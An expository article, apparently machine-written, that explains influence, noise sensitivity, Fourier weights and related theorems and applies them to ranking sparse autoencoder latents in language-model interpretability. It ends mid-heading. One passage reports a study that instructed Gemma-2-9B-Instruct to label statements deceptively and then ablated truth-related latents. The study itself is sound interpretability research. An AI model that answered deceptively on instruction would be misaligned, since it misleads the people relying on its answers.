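# Influence and noise sensitivity as measures of which neural network features matter

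## Network features, ablation and functions of on/off variables

Influence and noise sensitivity are two measures from the analysis of Boolean functions, which are functions of variables that can each be only on or off. The influence of a variable is the probability that flipping it changes the function's output. Noise sensitivity is the probability that the output changes when every variable flips independently with some small probability. These measures might help researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside trained neural networks, to identify which features a network's behaviour depends on. Their methods find thousands or even millions of candidate features in one network, and most of these features are off most of the time.

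Applying the theory requires first choosing the variables, deciding what counts as switching one off, and picking which output to measure.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers take as input. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token.

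Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers therefore mostly work with directions in the space of activation vectors. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure in that space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally influences it. The usual tool for finding features does not test the causal part of this definition.

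That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector x, the encoder computes one score per dictionary entry, aᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ come from training. An activation rule then turns each score into a number zᵢ that is either zero or positive. The decoder rebuilds the vector as

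x ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where dᵢ is the direction belonging to entry i and c is a constant vector. Each entry is a latent, and zᵢ is its activation on that token. The number of latents m usually far exceeds the length of x: Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4.

Standard SAE training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Without the penalty, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating any meaningful features. Neither term involves the language model's output, so training favours latents that help reconstruct x, whether or not later layers use them.

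The activation rule makes latents resemble on/off variables. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, for example, 99.9 per cent of the latents are zero on each token.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead gave each latent its own threshold θᵢ. Under their rule, JumpReLU, zᵢ equals aᵢ when aᵢ exceeds θᵢ and is zero otherwise. The rule is meant for latents whose scores stay slightly above zero on tokens where the feature is absent. ReLU lets these false positives through, and lowering the offset bᵢ to remove them also shrinks the activation on tokens where the feature is present. Raising the threshold avoids this shrinkage because it changes whether a latent fires but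 not how strongly it does.

The choice of rule also affects whether latents are separate variables. Under TopK, whether one latent fires depends on the scores of all the others. JumpReLU does not have this dependence, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaces TopK with JumpReLU after training to compute latents independently. Under either rule, a firing latent can take many positive values, so treating it as "on" is an approximation.

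### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with another value while the model runs and recording how the output changes. The unit may be a latent, a neuron or an attention head (a component that moves information from one token's position to another). In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ablate a latent by subtracting its contribution zᵢdᵢ from the activation vector and running the later layers on the result. This leaves in place the reconstruction error, which is the part of x that the SAE fails to rebuild. In the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the error held between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance.

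The experimenter chooses the replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Latents are an exception, since they are zero on most tokens.

A third option is to borrow the value from another input, which is activation patching. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", a pair that Marks and colleagues use. The model should continue the singular prompt with "is" and the plural one with "are". The procedure then runs as follows:

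1. Run the model on one prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one unit's activation with the stored value.
3. Measure how far the output has moved.

One prompt, called clean, elicits the behaviour under study, and the other is called corrupted. Noising copies a value from the corrupted run into the clean run and shows whether the clean value was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies a value from the clean run into the corrupted run and shows whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

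These two directions can give different results for the same unit, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If either of two units is enough for the right answer (an OR gate), noising one changes nothing, because the other still carries its clean value, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the answer requires both units (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one has no effect.

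Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as an output measure. It is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, so for the plural prompt it is the logit of "are" minus that of "is". The subtraction cancels whatever raises both logits equally, and the measure detects partial effects that leave the top answer unchanged. Probabilities respond less evenly: adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can mislead in a corrupted run, where the wrong answer usually starts with the higher logit. A patch that merely damages the model can lower that logit and so look like a repair. When a yes/no output is more convenient, the sign of the logit difference can be used, and Tiwari and colleagues count an answer as flipped when that sign changes.

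### What makes a feature load-bearing

A feature is load-bearing if changing its state changes the network's output in a given set of situations. A claim that a feature is load-bearing is incomplete unless it specifies a behaviour, a set of inputs and a replacement value. For example, a latent that determines whether the model writes "is" or "are" may have no effect on which noun comes next. Zero ablation changes nothing on inputs where a latent is inactive, because the latent's value is already zero.

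The replacement value determines what the feature's presence is compared with. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the units that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt identifies the units that represent the language. Zero-ablating either kind of unit would have an effect, but the experimenter could not tell from the effect alone which kind it was.

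Researchers often label a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly. Such a label describes what the latent responds to, but *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) warns that such activation evidence does not establish a causal contribution. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts latents by whether they mainly track the input or mainly affect the output.

The same caution applies to information that is decodable, meaning that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) can predict it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers link any information they find to later states or to behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count objects and finds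 mismatches in both directions. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little.

Tiwari and colleagues looked for this gap among SAE latents. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to label "True" or "False" and instructed it to answer deceptively. They ranked the latents by alignment with a truth probe, and separately by how steeply the True/False logit difference responds to each latent. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 per cent of statements. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for probe alignment flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random latents flipped 1 per cent. It took ablation to show that alignment with the probe was only a weak guide to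 a latent's causal role.

### Two functions of on/off variables

A pseudo-Boolean function takes n on/off variables and returns a number. If it returns only yes or no, it is a Boolean function. There are two ways to get such a function from a network, and "on" means something different in each.

For one fixed input, the value function v(S) is the model's output when the experimenter keeps the activations of the units in the set S and ablates all the others. Each on/off variable records whether the experimenter keeps a unit. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines v for the words of a prompt, masking every word outside S. It also applies the definition to attention heads, setting those outside S to zero, but there v is the accuracy over a set of exam questions instead of the output on one input. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) had already scored image classifiers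 this way, holding every filter outside S at its mean output. Even when v is computed over a whole dataset, an "on" variable means that the unit is kept. With n units there are 2ⁿ possible sets S, and each value of v requires at least one run of the model.

The activation-pattern function is built without ablation, by running the model over a dataset and recording, for each input, which units are on (firing) and what the model outputs. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, build such a function from the units of one layer and an output logit. Because the pattern leaves out the size of each activation, two inputs can share a pattern and still produce different outputs, so the function needs a convention such as averaging them. With more than a few dozen units, most patterns never occur in any dataset, and Reing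 and colleagues assign the missing ones the value zero.

An invented model with three latents shows how the two functions can differ. PLURAL fires on plural nouns, THESE fires on nouns that follow the word "these", and SCHOOL fires on nouns for people who work in schools. The model continues with "are" if PLURAL or THESE is active and with "is" otherwise, so SCHOOL has no effect.

| PLURAL | THESE | SCHOOL | Value function: answer to "These teachers" after ablating the latents marked 0 | Phrase on which exactly the latents marked 1 fire | Activation-pattern function: answer to that phrase |
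|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | are | These teachers | are |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | are | These cars | are |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | are | The teachers | are |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | are | The cars | are |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | are | none | no data |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | are | none | no data |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | is | The teacher | is |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | is | The car | is |

All three latents fire on "These teachers", so the experimenter can produce every row of the value function by ablating subsets of them. Ablating either PLURAL or THESE alone leaves the answer at "are", because the other is enough, but ablating both changes it to "is". On "The teachers", THESE does not fire, so ablating PLURAL alone changes the answer to "is".

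The activation-pattern function doesn't show that THESE is a backup for PLURAL. Across the six phrases, the answer is "are" exactly when PLURAL fires, so the simple rule "PLURAL" fits the data as well as the true rule "PLURAL or THESE". The rules differ only in the two rows where THESE fires without PLURAL, and no phrase produces those rows because "these teacher" is ungrammatical. A smaller dataset would be even more misleading. If it contained only "These teachers", "The teachers" and "The car", the answer would be "are" exactly when SCHOOL fires, although ablating SCHOOL never changes the answer.

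A researcher who wants to know what certain units contribute to the output on a given input needs the value function. However, ablation puts the model into states that ordinary text may never produce, such as THESE without PLURAL. The activation-pattern function shows how the output varies with the firing of units across the inputs a model actually receives, but a unit that only correlates with the output can look like a cause. Influence and noise sensitivity apply to both functions. On the value function they measure the effects of ablations, and on the activation-pattern function they measure differences between firing patterns, with values assigned by some convention to patterns that never occurred.

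## Influence and noise sensitivity defined, with a worked example

The geneticist Penrose introduced influence in 1946 as a measure of voting power, and the lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 (O'Donnell, 2021). Banzhaf studied the board of Nassau County, New York, whose members held 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, with 58 needed to win. Any two of the three largest members could win together, but one of them with all three smaller members had at most 56 votes. The member with 21 votes could therefore never change an outcome, and Banzhaf sued the board.

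Ben-Or and Linial introduced influence to computer science in 1985. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm published the first explicit study of noise sensitivity, *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions And Applications to Percolation*, in 2000.

The function g = C OR (A AND B) shows how the measures work using only three variables. It is on if C is on, or if A and B are both on. As a value function, g would describe a model that gives its original answer as long as unit C is kept rather than ablated, or A and B are both kept. The basic theory assumes that each variable is on with probability 1/2, independently of the others, although most latents are on far less often. For a value function, this means tossing a fair coin to decide whether to keep each unit.

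### Influence

A variable is pivotal on an input if flipping that variable alone changes the output, so its influence is the probability that it is pivotal on a random input. Three variables have only eight equally likely inputs, so the influences in g can be counted directly:

| A | B | C | g | Pivotal variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | on | none |
| on | on | off | on | A, B |
| on | off | on | on | C |
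| on | off | off | off | B, C |
| off | on | on | on | C |
| off | on | off | off | A, C |
| off | off | on | on | C |
| off | off | off | off | C |

Flipping C changes the output unless A and B are both on, so C is pivotal on six of the eight inputs and its influence is 3/4. A is pivotal on the two inputs where B is on and C is off, so its influence is 1/4. By symmetry, B also has influence 1/4.

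The total influence is the sum of the variables' influences, 5/4. It equals the average number of pivotal variables per input, so it is also called "average sensitivity".

Because influence is an average over inputs, it can differ from a variable's effect on a particular input. When all three variables are on, no single flip changes g, even though all three have positive influence. If a variable has zero influence, however, flipping it doesn't change the output on any input. In the earlier example of the phrase "These teachers", the value function was PLURAL OR THESE, so PLURAL and THESE each have influence 1/2 and SCHOOL has influence 0.

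A real-valued output, such as a logit difference, may change a little with every flip, so the definition has to take the size of the change into account. The half-difference for variable i is

Dᵢf(x) = [f(x with i on) − f(x with i off)] / 2,

and the influence of i is the average of its square. This agrees with the first definition when a yes/no output has the values +1 and −1. The half-difference is then +1 or −1 wherever i is pivotal and 0 elsewhere, so the average of its square is the probability that i is pivotal. Conventions differ for real-valued functions: Benjamini and colleagues average the absolute change instead of the squared half-difference.

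### The Fourier expansion

Influence and noise sensitivity can both be calculated from a single set of numbers, the function's Fourier coefficients. To define them, let on be +1 and off be −1, for the variables and for the output. For any set S of variables, write x(S) for their product, with x(S) = 1 if S is empty. Every function f of on/off variables has exactly one expansion of the form

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x(S),

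where the sum runs over all subsets S. The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. A function of n variables has 2ⁿ coefficients, as many as it has inputs, so the expansion contains the same information as a full table of outputs.

O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, construct the expansion one input at a time. Write a, b and c for the values of A, B and C. The expression

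(1 + a)/2 · (1 + b)/2 · (1 − c)/2

equals 1 when A and B are on and C is off, and 0 on the other seven inputs. Multiplying one such expression for each input by the function's output there, and adding the results, reproduces the function.

For g there is a shortcut. The output is off only when C is off and A and B are not both on, so

g = 1 − 2 · (1 − c)/2 · [1 − (1 + a)(1 + b)/4].

Multiplying this out gives

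g = 1/4 + (3/4)c + (1/4)a + (1/4)b + (1/4)ab − (1/4)ac − (1/4)bc − (1/4)abc.

The constant is the average output, which is 5/8 − 3/8 = 1/4 because g is on for 5/8 of inputs and off for 3/8. Each other coefficient is the average of g times the corresponding product. For example, g and C have the same value on 7/8 of inputs and opposite values on 1/8, so the coefficient of C is 7/8 − 1/8 = 3/4. The terms with two or three variables appear because the effect of one variable depends on the others. The longest term has three variables, so g has degree 3.

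The squares of the coefficients obey a simple rule. Multiplying x(S) by x(T) leaves the product of the variables that belong to exactly one of the two sets, because any variable in both contributes a square, which is 1. If S and T differ, at least one variable remains, and the product averages to zero because the variables are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. When f is squared and averaged, only the terms with S = T survive:

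average of f(x)² = Σ f̂(S)².

The square f̂(S)² is the function's weight on S. By Parseval's theorem, the weights add up to the average of f(x)², which is 1 for a yes/no function because f(x)² is always 1. For g, the weights are 1/16 on the constant, 9/16 on C and 1/16 on each of the other six sets. Grouped by degree, they are 1/16 at degree 0, 11/16 at degree 1, 3/16 at degree 2 and 1/16 at degree 3.

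### Influence from the coefficients

The formula for influence takes two steps, which Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, presents by treating the half-difference as a derivative. First, apply Dᵢ to a single product x(S). If S contains i, the result is the same product without variable i. If S does not contain i, flipping i has no effect on the product and the result is zero. The half-difference of the whole function is therefore

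Dᵢf(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x(S without i), summed over the sets S that contain i.

Second, apply Parseval's theorem to this new function. The average of its square is the sum of its squared coefficients, so

Infᵢ(f) = Σ f̂(S)², summed over the sets S that contain i.

Four sets contain C, and their weights are 9/16, 1/16, 1/16 and 1/16, which add up to 3/4. The four sets that contain A have weight 1/16 each, which makes 1/4. Both results match the count from the table. The half-difference itself shows when a variable matters. For A it is

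D_A g = (1/4)(1 + b)(1 − c),

which equals 1 when B is on and C is off, and 0 otherwise.

Adding up the influences of all variables counts each set S once for every variable in it, so the total influence is Σ |S| · f̂(S)², where |S| is the number of variables in S. For g this gives 1 × 11/16 + 2 × 3/16 + 3 × 1/16 = 5/4. The squared coefficients, or weights, of a yes/no function add up to 1, so total influence is also the weighted average degree of its terms. A high total influence means that much of the function's weight is on products of many variables.

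### Noise sensitivity and noise stability

Let x be a random input, and let y be a copy of x with each variable flipped independently with probability δ. The noise sensitivity NS(δ) is the probability that f(x) and f(y) differ. In an election, this is the probability that randomly misrecorded votes change the result.

Noise stability is the average of f(x) · f(y). For a yes/no function, this product is +1 when the outputs agree and −1 when they differ, so

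Stab(ρ) = 1 − 2 · NS(δ), with ρ = 1 − 2δ.

Here ρ is the correlation between a variable and its noisy copy. A flip rate of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8.

To express stability through the coefficients, expand both f(x) and f(y). This produces terms of the form f̂(S) · f̂(T) · x(S) · y(T). If S and T differ, some variable appears in only one of the products, and the term averages to zero. If they are the same, the term contains one factor xᵢyᵢ for each variable in S. Each factor averages ρ, and the factors are independent, so together they average ρ to the power |S|. The result is

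Stab(ρ) = Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S)².

Noise damps each weight according to its degree. At ρ = 0.8, a single variable keeps 80 per cent of its weight, a product of three keeps 51 per cent and a product of ten keeps 11 per cent. For g,

Stab(ρ) = 1/16 + (11/16)ρ + (3/16)ρ² + (1/16)ρ³.

At ρ = 0.8 this comes to 0.7645, so the noise sensitivity at a flip rate of 0.1 is (1 − 0.7645)/2, or about 0.118.

At low flip rates, two flips rarely happen together, so noise sensitivity is close to δ times the total influence. Heckel, Schober and Bossert (2011) note in *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* that this product is also an upper limit when the variables are uniform. For g, the limit is 0.0125 at a flip rate of 0.01, and the true value is 0.0124. At 0.1, the limit is 0.125 and the true value is 0.118. At 0.5, where the copy has no relation to the original, the limit is 0.625 and the true value is 0.469.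 The gap grows because one flip can undo the effect of another. If A and B are on and C is off, flipping A turns the output off, but flipping C as well turns it back on.

Noise sensitivity describes the whole function and does not rank its variables. Swapping A and C in g leaves the noise sensitivity at 0.118, even though A instead of C now has influence 3/4. If only variable i can flip, with probability δ, the output changes with probability δ · Infᵢ(f), so restricting the noise to one variable only rescales that variable's influence.

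### Stable influence

Stable influence combines noise with a separate score for each variable. O'Donnell defines it as the noise stability of the half-difference Dᵢf, which gives

Infᵢ(f) at correlation ρ = Σ ρ^(|S| − 1) · f̂(S)², summed over the sets S that contain i.

The variable's own term keeps its full weight, and other terms count for less the more other variables they involve. At ρ = 1 the formula gives ordinary influence, and at ρ = 0 it leaves only the squared coefficient of the variable's own term.

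At ρ = 0.8, the stable influence of C in g is

9/16 + 0.8 × 2/16 + 0.64 × 1/16 ≈ 0.70,

down from 0.75. For A it is

1/16 + 0.8 × 2/16 + 0.64 × 1/16 ≈ 0.20,

down from 0.25. A loses a fifth of its influence and C only about a sixteenth, because most of C's weight is in its own term.

These numbers have a direct meaning for g because g is monotone, which means that turning on a variable never turns the output off. For a monotone yes/no function, a variable's stable influence is the probability that it is pivotal on both the original input and its noisy copy. A is pivotal when B is on and C is off, which has probability 1/4. B and C both keep their values in the noisy copy with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so A's stable influence is 1/4 × 0.81, which is again about 0.20.

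In g, damping leaves the order of the variables unchanged, but it can reverse the order in other functions. Consider the real-valued function

f = 0.6p + 0.8q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅.

The influence of p is 0.36, and that of each q is 0.64. At ρ = 0.8, the value for p stays at 0.36, but the value for each q falls to 0.64 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.26. Each q has a larger effect than p, but its effect reverses direction whenever one of the other four q's flips. The better ranking depends on whether a feature's effect should persist when other features change slightly.

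Only a limited number of variables can have high stable influence. The sum of all stable influences multiplies the weight of each set of size k by kρ^(k−1), which is never more than 1/(1 − ρ). If the function's variance is at most 1, as it is for any yes/no function, the sum is also at most 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8 this limit is 5, so at most 50 variables can have a stable influence of 0.1 or more, even if the function has a million variables. Ordinary influence has no such limit, since every variable in a product of a million variables has influence 1.

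### The Banzhaf value

Influence measures how much a variable affects the output but not in which direction, whereas the Banzhaf value keeps the direction. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, define the Banzhaf value as the average output over random subsets that include a unit minus the average over those that do not. Each of the other units is included with probability 1/2. Averaging over all inclusion probabilities from 0 to 1 instead gives the Shapley value, another common measure of contribution.

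If an output of g counts as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, the average output is 1 when C is on and 1/4 when C is off, so the Banzhaf value of C is 3/4. For A, the averages are 3/4 and 1/2, so the Banzhaf value is 1/4. Both values equal the corresponding influences.

This agreement holds for every monotone yes/no function. When such a function has outputs of +1 and −1, the half-difference is always 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing. Its average is the single-variable coefficient f̂({i}), which equals the Banzhaf value on the 0/1 scale.

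Influence and the Banzhaf value differ when a variable pushes the output in different directions on different inputs. A XOR B is on when exactly one of the two variables is on. Turning on A turns the output on if B is off, and turns it off if B is on. These effects cancel, so both Banzhaf values are 0. Flipping either variable always changes the output, so both influences are 1. A researcher who averaged signed effects over random contexts would conclude that neither variable matters, even though together they fully determine the output.

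Heckel and colleagues reach a similar result with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the output. Knowing A alone does not help to predict A XOR B, so A's mutual information with the output is zero even though its influence is maximal. In g, C provides about 0.55 bits of information about the output and A about 0.05, so A has a third of C's influence but provides less than a tenth as much information. When variables are independent, the amounts of information they each provide alone about a yes/no output add up to at most one bit, whereas their influences can add up to the number of variables.

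For real-valued outputs, influence and the Banzhaf value can rank variables differently even when every effect is positive. Suppose one unit raises a logit difference by 2 in every context, and another raises it by 8 in a quarter of contexts and otherwise does nothing. Both have a Banzhaf value of 2. The first has a half-difference of 1 everywhere and an influence of 1. The second has a half-difference of 4 in a quarter of contexts, so its influence is 16/4 = 4. In general,

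influence = (average half-difference)² + variance of the half-difference.

The first part is the squared coefficient of the variable alone, which depends only on the Banzhaf value. The second part, the weight on larger sets containing the variable, measures how much the variable's effect varies with context. Reporting both measures would therefore distinguish a feature with a steady effect from one whose effect is occasional or changes direction.

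### Four standard functions

A dictator copies one variable and ignores the rest. AND is on only when all variables are on, majority follows the more common value, and parity is on when an odd number of variables are on. With nine variables, the measures are as follows:

| Function | Influence of each variable | Stable influence (ρ = 0.8) | Banzhaf value (0/1 output) | Total influence | Noise sensitivity (δ = 0.1) |
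|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 for one variable, 0 for the rest | 1 for one variable, 0 for the rest | 1 for one variable, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0.100 |
| AND | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| Majority | 0.273 | 0.142 | 0.273 | 2.46 | 0.176 |
| Parity | 1 | 0.168 | 0 | 9 | 0.433 |

The numbers for AND are low because its output is off on 511 of the 512 inputs, and most single flips leave it off. But when all nine variables are on, every one of them is pivotal. If AND were the value function of some behaviour, ablating any one unit from the intact model would destroy the behaviour, yet each unit would have an influence of only 0.004. This is because uniform influence weights the intact model the same as every other combination of kept and ablated units.

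Parity is at the other extreme, with all its weight on the set of all nine variables. Flipping any one variable changes the output, and noise damps the function heavily. As the number of variables grows, its noise sensitivity approaches 1/2 at any fixed flip rate strictly between 0 and 1, so the output on the original input becomes useless for predicting the output on a noisy copy.

The total influence of the majority function on n variables grows without limit, roughly as √(2n/π), which is about 25 for 1,001 variables. Its noise sensitivity, however, levels off as n grows, at about 0.205 for a flip rate δ of 0.1. The upper bound on noise sensitivity, δ times the total influence, is uninformative here because it is about 2.5, and a probability is never more than 1.

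High influence can even accompany low noise sensitivity. Benjamini and colleagues call it paradoxical that, among monotone functions whose variables all have equal influence, those with the largest influence are the least sensitive to noise. This happens because each variable's influence in a monotone yes/no function is its degree-1 coefficient, so larger influences put more of the fixed total weight at degree 1, where noise has the least effect.

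The effect already appears with nine variables. A two-level majority function divides them into three groups of three, takes the majority in each group, and then takes the majority of the three results. Each variable has influence 0.25, compared with 0.273 in an ordinary majority of all nine, but the noise sensitivity at a flip rate of 0.1 is slightly higher, at 0.179 compared with 0.176. At very low flip rates, the two-level majority has the lower noise sensitivity, because noise sensitivity is then almost proportional to total influence.

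## What Boolean theorems guarantee, and what estimating influence costs

In the majority function on nine variables, each variable has influence 0.273, but with 16,383 variables each has about 0.006. If a network's behaviour were spread this evenly over its latents, a ranking by influence would not single out any of them. Several theorems limit how evenly a function can spread its influence, each under its own assumption about the function. Like the basic theory, they assume that the variables are independent and that each is on half the time. Most guarantee that an influential variable exists without identifying it, so a researcher still has to find it by running the network many times.

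### Guarantees for yes/no outputs

The simplest guarantee comes from averaging. Total influence counts the weight of every non-empty set at least once, and those weights add up to the variance of f. Total influence is therefore at least Var(f), so at least one of the n variables has influence of at least Var(f)/n. A yes/no function that is on for half of its inputs has variance 1. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, a modest size, averaging therefore guarantees that some latent has an influence of at least 0.00006 on such a function.

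Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that every yes/no function has a variable with influence at least of order Var(f) · ln(n)/n. Ignoring the constant factor, this is 0.0006 for 16,384 latents, about ten times the lower bound from averaging. The guarantee is still too weak to help, because flipping a latent with that influence would change the answer in only 6 of every 10,000 random combinations.

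Apart from the constant, no better guarantee is possible for yes/no functions in general, as the tribes function of Ben-Or and Linial shows. The function divides the latents into groups, and its output is on if all the latents in at least one group are on. With 16,379 latents in 1,489 groups of 11, the output is off on 48 per cent of inputs. A latent is pivotal only if the other ten in its group are on, which has probability 1/1,024, and no other group is complete, which has probability 0.48. Every latent therefore has an influence of only 0.00047.

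Friedgut's theorem of 1998 shows that for any error ε, a yes/no function with total influence I agrees on all but a fraction ε of inputs with a junta that depends on at most 2^(cI/ε) variables, where c is a constant. This limit can be too large to prove what an interpretability researcher wants to know, that a few latents suffice. Even with c = 1, a total influence of 2 and an error of 10 per cent give a limit of 2²⁰, about a million variables. With the same c and 16,384 (2¹⁴) latents, the limit is below the total number of latents only if I/ε is below 14. A balanced function has total influence of at least 1, so this rules out errors below about 7 per cent.

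The tribes function shows why the limit is so weak. Its total influence is only 7.7, yet no small set of latents predicts it well. Someone who read 745 complete groups, half of all the latents, would still predict the function's output wrongly on 21 per cent of inputs.

Much stronger guarantees follow if a shallow decision tree computes the output. A decision tree reads one variable at a time, choosing each based on the values already read, and then outputs an answer. Its depth D is the largest number of variables it reads on any input. O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio proved in 2005 that if a tree of depth D computes f, some variable has influence at least Var(f)/D. For a balanced function and a tree of depth 10, this bound is 0.1, regardless of the number of latents.

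Their full inequality uses the probability that the tree reads each variable:

Var(f) ≤ Σ (probability that the tree reads i) · Infᵢ(f).

For the earlier function g = C OR (A AND B), a tree can read C first and stop if it is on, then read A and stop if it is off, and finally read B. It always reads C, reads A half the time and reads B a quarter of the time. The right-hand side is 3/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16, which equals the variance of g.

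It follows that the average number of variables read can replace the depth. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, gives the example of a function that is on if one particular variable is on, or if all the others are. With 16,384 variables, any tree for this function has a depth of at least 16,383, so the depth bound guarantees an influence of only 0.00006. But a tree that reads the particular variable first reads fewer than two variables on average, which guarantees an influence of about 0.5, compared with a true value of almost 1.

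However, a shallow tree is a strong assumption. A tree of depth 10 can read at most 1,023 variables, so assuming one rules out more than nine tenths of the latents. Averaging over the remaining 1,023 would guarantee that at least one has an influence of about 0.001, and the theorem raises this guarantee about a hundredfold, to 0.1.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

An answer probability is bounded rather than yes/no, and it may have low degree if only a few latents interact at a time. Aaronson and Ambainis (2009), in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, conjectured that every bounded function of low degree has an influential variable, however many variables there are. They were studying quantum algorithms, whose probability of answering yes is such a function. The conjecture was proved in November 2026. An AI research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof,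 Turturean published it, and the proof assistant Lean checked it.

By the theorem, if f has degree at most d and all its values lie between −1 and 1, some variable has influence at least

0.0000795 · Var(f)^(5/2) / d⁶.

The bound does not depend on the number of variables. To apply it to a network, let P be the value function that outputs the probability of the model's original answer, and let f = 2P − 1. If P has low degree and varies appreciably, its variation cannot be spread thinly over arbitrarily many latents.

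PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's announcement, includes a small polynomial that can serve as an example. With 1 for on and 0 for off, it is

P = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

After P is rescaled to 2P − 1, variable 4 has influence 0.25, variables 1 and 2 have influence 0.02 each, and variable 3 has influence 0.01. The degree is 2 and the variance is 0.29, so the theorem guarantees only that the largest influence is at least 0.00000006, which is less than one four-millionth of its actual value.

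The small constant and the sixth power of d also matter for dictionaries of real size. Turturean quotes an older bound by Defant, Mastyło and Pérez, Var(f)²/(d⁴e^(4d)), which shrinks exponentially as the degree d grows. The table compares the two bounds at variance 1, the most favourable case, and gives the number of latents beyond which the new bound is better than plain averaging.

| Degree | Bound of Defant, Mastyło and Pérez | Turturean's bound | Latents needed for the new bound to beat averaging |
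|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.00008 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 |
| 3 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 million |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 200 million |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 13 billion |

For 16,384 latents and any degree above 1, averaging therefore gives a better guarantee than the new theorem. Even for the SAE with 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, the new bound helps only up to degree 3. The new theorem improves how the bound grows with the degree. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* that earlier attempts relied on the hypercontractive inequality, a tool for low-degree polynomials that makes an exponential dependence on the degree unavoidable.

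According to Turturean, better versions of two steps in the proof would multiply the bound by 8. It is unknown whether a bound of order Var(f)²/d⁴ holds. With a constant of 1, such a bound would guarantee 0.06 at degree 2, enough to be useful.

The theorem also implies a way of predicting P from a few latents. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes the procedure for quantum algorithms: find an influential variable, read it, and repeat until no influential variable is left, at which point the polynomial is nearly constant. Applied to P, this builds a decision tree that checks at each step whether a particular latent is kept. The worst-case bound on the tree's depth is too large to help in practice. For degree 2, an error of 0.1 and failure on at most 10 per cent of inputs, Turturean's exponents allow about 7 × 10²⁶ readings, but there are only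 16,384 latents. Only an experiment can show whether the same greedy procedure stops after ten readings on a real network.

The theorem also has a version for variables that are on with a probability other than 1/2. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) proves that the versions imply one another, with losses that depend polynomially on the smaller of the on and off probabilities. A guarantee carried over from one version to another is therefore weaker for variables that are almost always off.

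### Why a raw logit does not qualify

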